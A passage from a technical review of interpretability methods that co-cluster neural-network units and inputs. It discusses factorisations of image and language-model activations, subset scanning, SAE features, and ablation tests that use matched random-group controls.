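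Their main example is ResNet-18, an image network, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes that are grouped into 20 broader superclasses. The network was about 74% accurate. They analysed three of its layers on 3,000 images, with 20 components, and named each component after the superclass with the most weight in it.

Many components are easy to recognise. One has most of its weight on willows, maples, pines and oaks, another on sharks, dolphins and whales, and a third on bees, beetles and spiders. Others include items that don't fit their names. "Household electrical devices" combines telephones with cockroaches and cups, "vehicles" includes tigers, and "large omnivores and herbivores" has lawn mowers and camels at the top. The 2022 paper shows only ten of the 20 components, for brevity, and leaves out these three, so the results look cleaner than they were.

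A factorisation of the pixels alone might produce some of the same groups, because photographs of sharks and whales are mostly blue and photographs of trees are mostly green. A second experiment, which left the pixels out, partly addresses this problem. Saini and Papalexakis trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and then showed it CIFAR-100 images. One component grouped willows, maples, oaks and palms, although the network had not been trained to recognise trees. But colour can still influence a network's activations, and "whale, rocket, dolphin, sea" looks like a group of blue photographs.

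Saini and Papalexakis used TCAV to test whether the groups mattered to the network. TCAV takes example images of a concept, finds the direction in a layer that separates them from other images, and measures whether moving in that direction raises a class score. For a component with dolphins, whales and plains, the CIFAR-10 classes with the highest TCAV scores were ship, airplane and bird. Saini and Papalexakis explain this by the blue backgrounds that all of these tend to share. The test was useful because someone who saw only the dolphins and whales might have labelled the component "sea animals". However, TCAV finds its direction using only the component's images, not its unit weights, so it would give the same result if those weights were completely wrong.

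They also compared the pixel patterns with heat maps from LIME and Grad-CAM, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. They did this by eye, using the top image of each component. The patterns often covered the object but sometimes covered the background. Each pattern belongs to a whole component, so, like Watanabe's pixel correlations, it works better for objects in the middle of the frame, such as tulips, than for objects that can be anywhere.

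### Separation between unit groups in deeper layers

The most interesting finding about the units is that components share fewer of them in deeper layers. For each layer, Saini and Papalexakis calculated the cosine similarity between the unit weights of every pair of components:

$$\cos(o, o') = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2}\, \sqrt{\sum_i o_i'^2}}$$

In the earlier factorisation of cats and cars, the unit weights were (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), so the similarity is 1/5, all of it from the shared unit. The similarity is 0 for components with no units in common and 1 for components with proportional weights. In ResNet-18, the similarities between different components fell from the first layer studied to the third. VGG-11, another image network, showed a similar trend. This trend also agrees with Sadeghi's finding that neurons in later layers respond to fewer classes.

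Some of this trend could come from sparsity alone. If each component gave equal weight to a random 50% of the units in a layer, two components would have a similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 if each used a random 10%. A layer where fewer units fire on each image will therefore tend to have better separated components, even if the units aren't organised into groups. Shuffling the weights within each component and recalculating the similarities would show how much of the separation sparsity explains. Neither paper reports this comparison.

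In the 2022 paper, Saini and Papalexakis tested one aspect of stability. Their factorisation penalises large image weights, and they varied the strength of this penalty from 0.001 to 1. They compared the runs using CKA, a score that is 1 if two runs find the same pattern of similarities between images. All pairs of runs scored 0.95 or 0.96, so the similarities between images stayed nearly the same. This comparison doesn't show whether the unit groups are stable, or whether another sample of photographs would produce the same components.

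### Blocks of unusual activations

*Subset scanning* looks for blocks whose activations are unusual compared with a reference set. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, used it to find computer-generated images in a batch. They recorded each unit's activations on real images, then replaced every activation in the batch with a p-value, roughly the share of real images on which that unit responded at least as strongly. With 250 real images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/251.

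If nothing is unusual, about 5% of the p-values in any block fixed in advance should be below 0.05. The scan looks for a block with many more. For a block of $N$ entries, of which $N_\alpha$ are below a threshold $\alpha$, one of their scores is

$$N \left[ q \log\frac{q}{\alpha} + (1-q) \log\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha} \right], \qquad q = \frac{N_\alpha}{N}$$

and the scan keeps the threshold that gives the highest score. At a threshold of 0.05, a block of 1,000 entries with 150 low p-values scores about 70. A block of ten entries with five low p-values scores only 8.3, even though its share of low values is much higher. The scan can therefore pick up a faint pattern if enough images and units share it.

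Like LAS, the search alternates between the two sides of the table:

1. Start with a random set of images and a random set of units.
2. For the current units, sort the images by their share of p-values below the threshold. Score the top image, the top two, the top three and so on, and keep the best set.
3. Do the same for the units, with the current images.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising, then start again from another random choice.

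For fixed units and a fixed threshold, the best set of images is always the first few in this order. With 100 images, the search needs to score only 100 sets per threshold instead of about $10^{30}$. It also chooses the block's size as it goes, whereas LAS sets the size first and adjusts it later. Like LAS, the whole search can still stop at a local optimum.

A block shows only how the new inputs differ from the reference set, so its meaning depends on what that set contains. For example, if the reference set is full of taxis, a unit that detects wheels and fires on every taxi will not be in a block, because its response is normal for that set.

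Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, applied the scan to networks that generate images. They tried to distinguish batches that contained "creative" images from batches of ordinary ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a batch with creative images scores higher than one without (0.5 is chance). For comparison, they also scanned images one at a time.

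| Images | One at a time | Batch, 10% creative | Batch, 50% creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| Clothing | 0.596 | 0.962 | 0.990 |
| Both kinds | 0.626 | 0.949 | 0.998 |

The joint scan reached an AUC of 0.972 for the digits because the creative images had unusual activations in the same units. The additional evidence in a batch doesn't explain the gap between this and the one-image AUC of about 0.53. If we averaged the one-image scores over a batch of 100 images, ten of them creative, the average would shift by a tenth as much as a single creative image's score. Its random variation would also be a tenth as large, so the AUC would stay about the same.

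This is also a fair comparison with chance, because the researchers ran the same search on batches that contained no creative images.

The method used to make the creative images finds units that are normally quiet and switches some of them on while the network generates an image. A scan for units with unusually high activations should therefore find them. Human evaluators decided which of the resulting images counted as creative, but the AUCs compare those images with ordinary ones. Comparing them with images from the same process that the evaluators did not find creative would better test whether the scan detects creativity or only the switched-on units.

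Cintas and colleagues also scanned a network that generates paintings and asked ten volunteers to judge images that the scan had helped to select. The volunteers found 78% of them creative. They report no comparable percentage for images chosen without the scan, so the 78% could be due to generous judging. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) later applied the scan to language models and searched for unusually low activations as well as high ones.

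### Checks on the inputs and checks on the units

A block has two halves, and these studies mostly checked the inputs.

| Study | Evidence about the inputs | Evidence about the units |
|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | Words share a part of speech or a sentiment | None from switching units off |
| Lu | Inputs share features | Ablation, with no effect size in the abstract |
| Saini and Papalexakis | Superclasses, TCAV | Less overlap between components in deeper layers |
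| Cintas and colleagues | Detection of unusual batches, human ratings | Indirect, through better detection |

Inputs are easier to check than units, because anyone can see that four photographs show trees, while a list of unit numbers means nothing by itself. But most checks on the inputs would still succeed if an algorithm paired the right photographs with the wrong units.

The held-out test from the last section can check the units without ablation if we add random groups of units as a control. New photographs of trees should excite the units from a tree block more than they excite random groups of the same size. Saini and Papalexakis used 3,000 images, and the CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000, so they had enough unused photographs to try this.

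## Applying the methods to language models

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. One part of a layer, the attention block, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, the *feed-forward block* or MLP, works on one token at a time. It turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, multiplies the results by a set of output weights, and adds the product to the residual stream. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the block's neurons.

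The rows of the table could be these neurons, the coordinates of the residual stream, or features that a second network learned from either. The columns are usually tokens in context.

### What changes in the table

Llama-3.1-8B, the open model in most of the studies below, has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers. With ten million tokens, the table for a single layer has 143 billion entries and takes about 570 gigabytes. Spectral methods are still feasible, because the matrix of unit similarities is only 14,336 by 14,336. But sparse storage no longer helps, since the nonlinear functions in most current models almost never output exactly zero.

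Ten million tokens also contain less evidence than ten million distinct, unrelated examples would. About one English word in twenty is "the", so a method that minimises total error may devote its groups to common words. Tokens from the same document are related, like patches of one photograph.

Many entries are negative, and the sign changes a neuron's effect on the output. A neuron adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If those weights raise "Monday" and lower "Friday", an activation of 3 favours "Monday" and an activation of −3 favours "Friday". Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative row is therefore a better default here than taking absolute values or clipping at zero.

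A few units can dominate the others. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ranked Llama's neurons by their influence on each prediction. They found 17 "always on" neurons that were among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, compared with 0.03% for a random neuron, and removed them from the groups they found. A similar row in an activation table would weaken the leading singular vectors, as the always-active unit did in the spectral example. But the network may still depend on such neurons, and the researchers left them switched on in some of their tests.

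Finally, more units have mixed responses. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in layer 5 of a Llama model. One description links the neuron to code that selects fields, often after a command like "Select". But when the researchers clustered the pieces of text that activate it, one cluster contained strings of letters that don't resemble ordinary words.

One way to handle such a neuron is to split it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this from the weights alone. They look for directions close to the neuron's weights that strongly promote or suppress only a few tokens, and call each one a channel. To test a channel, they described it in words and checked whether new texts that fit the description activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. In layer 18 of Llama, 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% for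 the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders and 25% by chance. An analyst could give each channel its own row, but they ran 50 rounds of the search per weight vector, so a layer could have more than 700,000 rows.

### The same information on different axes

Suppose two units each fire at 2 on their own input and not on the other's. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & -1.41 \\ 1.41 & 1.41 \end{pmatrix}$$

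Rotating back restores the original table, so the rotation loses no information. The distance between the two inputs is still 2.83, so clustering only the inputs by distance gives the same result as before. But the two blocks are gone, because each unit now responds to both inputs with the same strength, and only one sign differs.

Splitting the rows by sign would fix this small example, but it doesn't work in general. In the example, the first unit's positive row fires on one input and its negative row on the other. With four units and four inputs, a suitable rotation gives every unit a response of the same size to every input. After splitting, one row fires on all four inputs. The other nonempty rows each fire on two inputs, and every possible pair appears exactly once, so the split rows give no basis for choosing one grouping over another.

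This is a serious problem for the residual stream. In a model like Llama, we could fold the normalisation scale factors into the weights, then rotate the residual stream and adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it, without changing the outputs. The design doesn't favour any set of axes, so blocks of residual-stream coordinates may have no special meaning even if the network has clear groups of features.

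Feed-forward neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The simplest such function sets negative values to zero, so it leaves the original second column, (0, 2), unchanged. If we rotate first, the column is (−1.41, 1.41), the function turns it into (0, 1.41), and rotating back gives (1, 1), so the choice of axes now affects the result. Researchers call this a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with the axes, though it doesn't guarantee that they will, as the neurons with mixed responses show.

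### Neurons or sparse-autoencoder features

The strongest recent evidence for using neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for small sets of units that are enough for a model to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each unit's contribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units, and set all the others to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained on 40 new pairs.

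In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output. The output is the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so this is close to a real version of the rotation example, although the matrix isn't a pure rotation because the output has fewer coordinates than there are neurons. With a better attribution score, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, as well as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features did.

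Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Melander and colleagues trained on contributions, can also learn features from a model's activations. These features would make convenient rows because each is meant to have one meaning, and their values are usually non-negative and mostly zero, so Dhillon's method could use them without conversion. They also offer a way to use the residual stream, since the SAE learns its own directions and doesn't depend on the original axes.

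Clustering SAE features requires training a second network, the SAE, which reconstructs the first network's activations imperfectly. A larger SAE may split one feature into several, so a "block" of its features could just be the pieces of a single feature from a smaller SAE. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, also cite evidence that two SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A stability check for blocks of SAE features therefore needs to retrain the SAE as well as rerun the clustering.

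I would start with neurons, but the result from Arora and colleagues doesn't show that neurons form blocks. It comes from subject-verb agreement, a narrow task with templated sentences, and a small circuit for one task need not be a group that the network reuses elsewhere. In a second task, on state capitals, they traced a circuit of 257 neurons for a question about Dallas. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. They list better ways of clustering neurons among the things their approach still needs.

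### Factorising feed-forward activations

Shafran and colleagues come closest to clustering neurons and tokens together in a large language model. They apply semi-non-negative factorisation to one layer's activations. After each update, they keep only the largest 1% of each component's neuron weights by absolute value, which leaves about 143 neurons per component in Llama. Each component is therefore a graded block with a short list of neurons and a ranked list of tokens, both of which can overlap with those of other components.

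The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 components per layer. The main dataset had only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by GPT-4o-mini. In Llama, one component's top tokens came from forms of the word "resonate", and another's came from phrases about establishing or implementing something.

GPT-4o-mini described each component from its top tokens, then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. Each sentence's activations were compared with the component's neuron weights. The component's score was the logarithm of the ratio between the average for the sentences that fit and the average for those that didn't, so 0 means no difference. In Llama, the mean score was 2.99 in layer 0, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in layer 31, and more than 75% of components scored above zero in most layers. The components did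 about as well as large public SAEs, and better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences.

This test uses new inputs and checks the neuron weights, which most of the earlier studies of image and recurrent networks did not do. It is also easy to pass, because the instructions asked for neutral sentences on a completely unrelated topic. A component that responds to all food could therefore pass with the label "pizza".

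The second test was *steering*, which means pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes. A component's direction in the residual stream is

$$f_c = \sum_i W_{ic}\, v_i$$

where $W_{ic}$ is the weight of neuron $i$ in component $c$, and $v_i$ is the neuron's output weight vector. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the words "I think that" and added the direction or its opposite at seven strengths, with eight continuations for each, or 112 in total. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency. Each component kept the score from its best setting.

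They compared the components with both kinds of SAE and with difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on 72 neutral sentences from those on 72 sentences about the concept. The components beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The paper gives the baseline scores only in a chart. In Llama, the components' combined scores for concept and fluency were low on a scale that goes up to 2. They rose from 0.10 in layer 0 to 0.45 in layer 23, then fell to 0.31 in layer 31.

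The comparison probably favours factorisation somewhat. Its components came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts, while the features from the public SAEs were a random sample. Training an SAE on 200 sentences is also difficult, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge. In later layers, the descriptions for every method came from the tokens that each direction promotes, so it is less surprising that steering with that direction promotes the same tokens. The comparison did not include a random group of neurons as a control, so the scores rank the methods but don't show how far any of them is above chance.

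The more interesting result is about neurons that belong to several components. Shafran and colleagues factorised activations on 200 sentences about time and found a component for each day of the week. The seven components shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. They then amplified each set in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's scores for the names of the days:

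| Amplified neurons | "Monday" | "Thursday" | "Sunday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Monday only | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The core raises all the days, and each day's own neurons raise that day and mostly lower the others. Saturday's neurons, however, also raised "Sunday" by 0.7. A block-diagonal method would lose this structure.

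A larger experiment factorised the components again to group narrow ones under broader "parents". In Llama, the 50 tokens that a parent promoted most included 46% of the tokens that its narrower components promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen components. This control makes the result good evidence that the hierarchy reflects something in the layer.

It is less clear how stable the components are. Three ways of choosing the starting values gave similar average scores, but semi-non-negative factorisation has many equally good solutions, so different components could get the same scores. Shafran and colleagues also did not go beyond 500 components. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the method can compete with SAEs in small evaluations but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

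*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) used the same factorisation earlier. It encourages each input to use few components but doesn't limit the number of coordinates in each component. Because of this choice, it finds directions with example inputs, which can be useful, but doesn't identify groups of units.

### Studies that group only one side

A limited search found no study that runs spectral co-clustering on the units and tokens of a large language model. It may have missed some, especially work on SAE features or on the experts in mixture-of-experts models. The closest example is Ming and colleagues' work on recurrent networks with a few hundred units per layer. Most recent studies group either the units or the inputs, but not both.

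To group neurons, Shilov and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's top prediction on each of ten million prompts. They take the absolute value and keep the five neurons with the highest values in each layer. They connect two neurons if they appear together much more often than expected from their separate frequencies, with a z-score of at least 8. A community-detection algorithm then splits this graph into densely connected groups.

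The size of the dataset helps pairwise methods detect weak correlations. In the earlier example of eight units that each fired on 5% of inputs and shared only 0.1%, the correlation was 0.019, too weak to detect with 10,000 inputs. The z-score is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 60 with ten million inputs and would reach 8 with fewer than 200,000.

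Shilov and colleagues match prompts to groups of neurons after finding the groups. A new prompt matches a group if removing the group changes the prediction, but removing the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers instead does not. One group makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts it matched, 99.7% ended in "an". The method therefore pairs neurons with inputs, but the inputs never influence each other's grouping.

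Across all the groups, 10.3% of new prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a group could explain, and 3.3% had at least twelve such layers. The low coverage could mean that most predictions rely on many neurons at once, or that the search missed groups. Either way, it is a reason not to generalise from the small circuits for subject-verb agreement to ordinary text.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) groups the inputs separately for each neuron. It measures how much the distributions of a neuron's activations overlap between each pair of seven languages. It then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and keeps the neuron if the overlap is small enough. In Llama, this gave 232 neurons for the pair Chinese and Japanese. Replacing their activations with averages from the other languages made the model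 much worse at predicting both languages.

The neurons that share a set of languages look like a block, and different blocks can have languages in common. But the method never compares neurons with each other. It also treats each language as one column, so it can't find a group that responds to legal texts in every language.

This study also gives the clearest evidence that negative activations matter. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near −0.2 on English and near −0.05 on other languages. Older methods count how often a neuron is above zero, so they would not distinguish English from the rest. Intervening on the English neurons selected by these methods had no measurable effect, while intervening on those selected from the full activation distributions did. Clipping negative values would remove the same information from a co-clustering table.

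Choosing the inputs in advance can mislead researchers, as work on rare-token neurons shows. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) held each neuron in a model's last feed-forward layer at its average activation and measured how the model's error on uncommon words changed. In one small model, 1.7% of neurons had an exceptionally strong influence on this error. In a follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same researchers tested whether such neurons form separate modules. They linked neurons by the mutual information between their activations and compared the resulting clusters with those of random neurons. They concluded that the neurons act together without forming discrete clusters.

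The coordination was modest. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in these neurons was 72% of the number of neurons, compared with 89% for random neurons. The test for modules averages over all rare tokens, so it could miss a small group of neurons that responds to only one kind of rare word, such as chemical names or old surnames, just as pairwise measures missed the eight units. Biclustering the same neurons and tokens would be a better test.

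## Testing whether a block does anything in the network

Suppose an algorithm returns a block of three units and 40 photographs of taxis. We could make three claims about the block, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The units respond together | The block itself, if it beats a null model |
| The units carry usable information about the inputs | A test on held-out inputs |
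| The network uses the units together | An intervention, such as switching the units off |

We can test for usable information by training a simple classifier to detect taxis from the three activations and trying it on new photographs. If the classifier works, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, and we can't tell whether it does from the activation matrix alone.

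### Same activations, different effects

In an invented example, three units fire at 1 on every taxi and at 0 on everything else, so their rows in the activation matrix are identical. Their weights on the network's output are +2, −2 and 0, so on a taxi they add 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 to the output.

| Units removed | Change in the output on a taxi |
|---|---|
| +2 unit | −2 |
| −2 unit | +2 |
| Zero-weight unit | 0 |
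| +2 and −2 units | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

The zero-weight unit detects taxis perfectly but doesn't affect this output. The other two units affect the output a great deal, yet removing the whole block has no effect, so a test that removes only whole blocks would miss their influence.

Units that cancel on some inputs can still be useful on others. If a new photograph activates only the +2 unit, the output rises by 2, so the pair can detect whatever excites one unit and not the other. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector in InceptionV1 that works in a similar way. Wheels at the bottom of its view and windows at the top excite it, while wheels at the top and windows at the bottom inhibit it.

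### Grouping by response and grouping by effect

How often do units that respond alike also have similar effects? Lange, Rolnick and Kording studied this in *Clustering units in neural networks* by grouping the same units in several ways. They used four measures of similarity. Two are "upstream", meaning that they depend on how inputs drive the units:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1} \left| \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(h_i(x_k) - \bar h_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k) - \bar h_j\right) \right|$$

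$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \left| \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_p \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p} \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p} \right|$$

Here $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $k$, $\bar h_i$ is its average, and $p$ runs over the pixels. $S^{\text{cov}}$ is high if the activations of two units rise and fall together across inputs, and $S^{\text{in}}$ is high if changes to the same pixels affect both activations.

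The other two are "downstream" and depend on how the units drive the output:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \left| \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i} \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

$$S^{\text{loss}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \left| \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\, \partial h_j} \right|$$

Here $y_o$ is the network's score for class $o$, and $L$ is the *loss*, the error that training minimises. $S^{\text{out}}$ is high if two units affect the same class scores, and $S^{\text{loss}}$ is high if one unit's effect on the loss depends strongly on the other's activation. Each measure also has a normalised version, $S_{ij}/\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, making eight measures in all. Normalising $S^{\text{cov}}$ gives the absolute correlation.

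In the taxi example, $S^{\text{cov}}$ is the same for every pair of units. $S^{\text{out}}$ is 4 between the +2 and −2 units and 0 between either of them and the zero-weight unit. $S^{\text{out}}$ groups the two opposing units because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

To turn similarities into groups, Lange and colleagues maximised a score from network science called *modularity*:

$$Q = \sum_c \left( e_c - a_c^2 \right)$$

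where $e_c$ is the share of all similarity that lies between members of group $c$, and $a_c$ is the share that involves its members at all, with half of each link counted for each end. Suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 3 within each pair and 1 between units from different pairs. Then each $e_c$ is 0.3 and each $a_c$ is 0.5, so $Q$ is 2 × (0.3 − 0.25) = 0.1. Putting all four units in one group gives 0. The method chooses the number of groups itself, and rarely used more than six for a layer of 64 units.

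The researchers trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They trained nine networks with each of 30 settings, which varied two penalties on large weights and the amount of *dropout*, a technique that switches off random units during training. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80% and analysed the other 249, along with 500 untrained ones.

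The upstream measures usually gave similar groupings of units, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Lange and colleagues had expected all the measures to give broadly similar results.

The downstream measures agreed with each other about as much in untrained networks as in trained ones, while the upstream measures came to agree only through training. One possible reason is that the class scores are a fixed weighted sum of the second hidden layer's activations, so $S^{\text{out}}$ for that layer depends only on the outgoing weights and not on the input digits. Comparing it with $S^{\text{cov}}$ therefore directly tests whether units that fire together have similar outgoing weights, and mostly they did not.

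These are small, fully connected networks with only ten classes, and the researchers say it isn't obvious whether MNIST has a meaningful modular solution. I would not expect the same amount of disagreement in an image network with hundreds of channels per layer or in a language model. Groups with separate jobs might be more common there, because those networks have more distinct jobs to do. But the finding is reason enough not to assume that an activation block is a functional group. The downstream measures are also gradients, which describe the effect of a tiny change in a unit and can differ from the effect of removing it.

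### Selective units and important units

The units in a block are usually selective, because they respond much more strongly to some inputs than to others. It is tempting to assume that such units are also the most important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for classes of input. They defined a unit's selectivity as

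$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. In the first toy table, with vehicles and dogs as the classes, the wheel unit scores (8 − 0.5)/(8 + 0.5), or 0.88, and the curve unit scores 0.02.

They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

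Some of the negative correlation may come from pooling the layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while removing units did more harm in early layers, so the pooled data would show a negative correlation even if no single layer did. When Morcos and colleagues checked each layer separately, they found a negative relationship mainly in the early layers and none in the later ones. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information.

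Removing one unit at a time can also understate its importance if another unit carries the same signal. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all units:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

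With a negative $\alpha$, the network learns to classify images with less selective units. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, the results were:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from $\alpha = 0$ |

A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its most activating class as to the others. At 0.12, the ratio is about 1.3. An activation matrix from the network in the last row would therefore have much fainter class blocks, although the network classifies images about as well. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

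The network might have kept its selectivity and only moved it to combinations of units, as in the earlier rotation example. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to combinations of units.

This is good evidence that image networks can work without strongly class-selective units, but it doesn't show that networks that have learned such units don't use them. Other ablation studies have had conflicting results. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing class-selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the classes those units were selective for. Accuracy on other classes often rose, so the loss might not show in overall accuracy. When Amjad and colleagues removed single units, selectivity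 seemed unimportant, but it seemed beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. All these results concern selectivity for classes, so they may not apply to blocks for a feature such as glare or yellow paint.

### Why random groups can look specific

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared activity with ablation on a table much like ours. They trained the same convolutional architecture on three sets of small images: handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and clothing. For each network, they recorded 17,280 neurons on 9,984 test images. The mapping method UMAP placed neurons with similar activations near each other on a flat map.

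They coloured this map in three ways: by how strongly each neuron responded to an example image, by how selective it was for a class, and by how much removing it changed the accuracy on each class. The three pictures did not match, as they would have if the same neurons were active, selective and important. In the clothing network, the neurons most selective for trousers formed different clusters from those most active on a picture of trousers. Removing some neurons improved accuracy on another class.

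The comparison is visual, and the activity map uses one image per class, so we can't tell from it how large the mismatch is. Meyes and colleagues also point out that removing a single neuron can't show whether that neuron matters by itself or only as part of a longer path.

Their most useful result for testing blocks is that removing units at random lowers accuracy much more on some classes than on others. They switched off a random half of the units in one layer and repeated this 100 times with different selections. In the network for Japanese characters, for example, removing half of the units in the first convolutional layer cut accuracy by 30.9 points on one character and 0.4 on another.

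If co-clustering had given us those same randomly chosen units, and we had named them after the character whose accuracy fell most, the ablation would have seemed to confirm the name. Some inputs are easier to disrupt than others, so a drop in accuracy on particular inputs is weak evidence until we know how much ablating random groups of units lowers accuracy on the same inputs.

### A test protocol

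Lu and Ester's ablation of biclustered modules is an early example of testing blocks by intervention. A fuller test could go as follows:

1. Find the blocks and write a rule for each block's inputs using discovery data only. Apply the rules to held-out inputs.
2. Run the intact network on the held-out inputs and record the loss and accuracy for each one.
3. Remove one block's units, run the same inputs again, and average the changes separately for the block's own inputs and for all others.
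4. Remove many random groups of the same size from the same layer. Replace each unit in the block with a random unit that has a similar average activation on the block's own inputs.
5. Compare the block with these random groups on both averages.

Damage to the network can raise the loss without lowering accuracy. If the probability of "taxi" for an image of a taxi falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer is still correct, but the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.01 to 0.51.

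We need to match for activity because many units are silent on any given input. Setting a silent unit to zero changes nothing, so zeroing a block of active units would have a much larger effect than zeroing random groups made up mostly of silent ones. If the layer has too few units with similar activity on the block's inputs, we can match on average activity over all inputs, but that is a weaker control.

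Here are some invented results, as drops in accuracy in percentage points:

| Block | Own inputs | Other inputs | Random groups, own inputs | Random groups, other inputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 30 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Specific effect |
| Dog | 30 | 28 | 4 | 4 | General effect |
| Boat | 30 | 2 | 29 | 2 | No more than other active units |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No effect found |

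Removing the taxi units impairs the network's recognition of taxis and little else, and removing matched random groups does much less damage. Removing the dog units impairs recognition of almost everything, so "dog units" would be a misleading name. They might detect edges that happen to be common in the dog photographs.

The boat block has the same drops as the taxi block, but so do random groups. Boats may be easy to disrupt, like the Japanese character. Sparsity can also produce this pattern, because setting a unit to zero changes nothing on inputs where it is already silent. Sparse activations therefore almost guarantee a small drop on other inputs, so the real test is to compare the block with matched groups on the block's own inputs.

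A table with one row for each block of units and one column for each block's inputs also helps, because averaging over all other inputs could hide overlap between blocks. For example, removing either the taxi units or the bus units might harm performance on both taxis and buses.

### Whether the units work together

A 30-point drop could come from a single unit in the block. To check, we can also remove the units one at a time. If removing one of them causes the whole drop, that unit is important, but the network may not use the block as a group.

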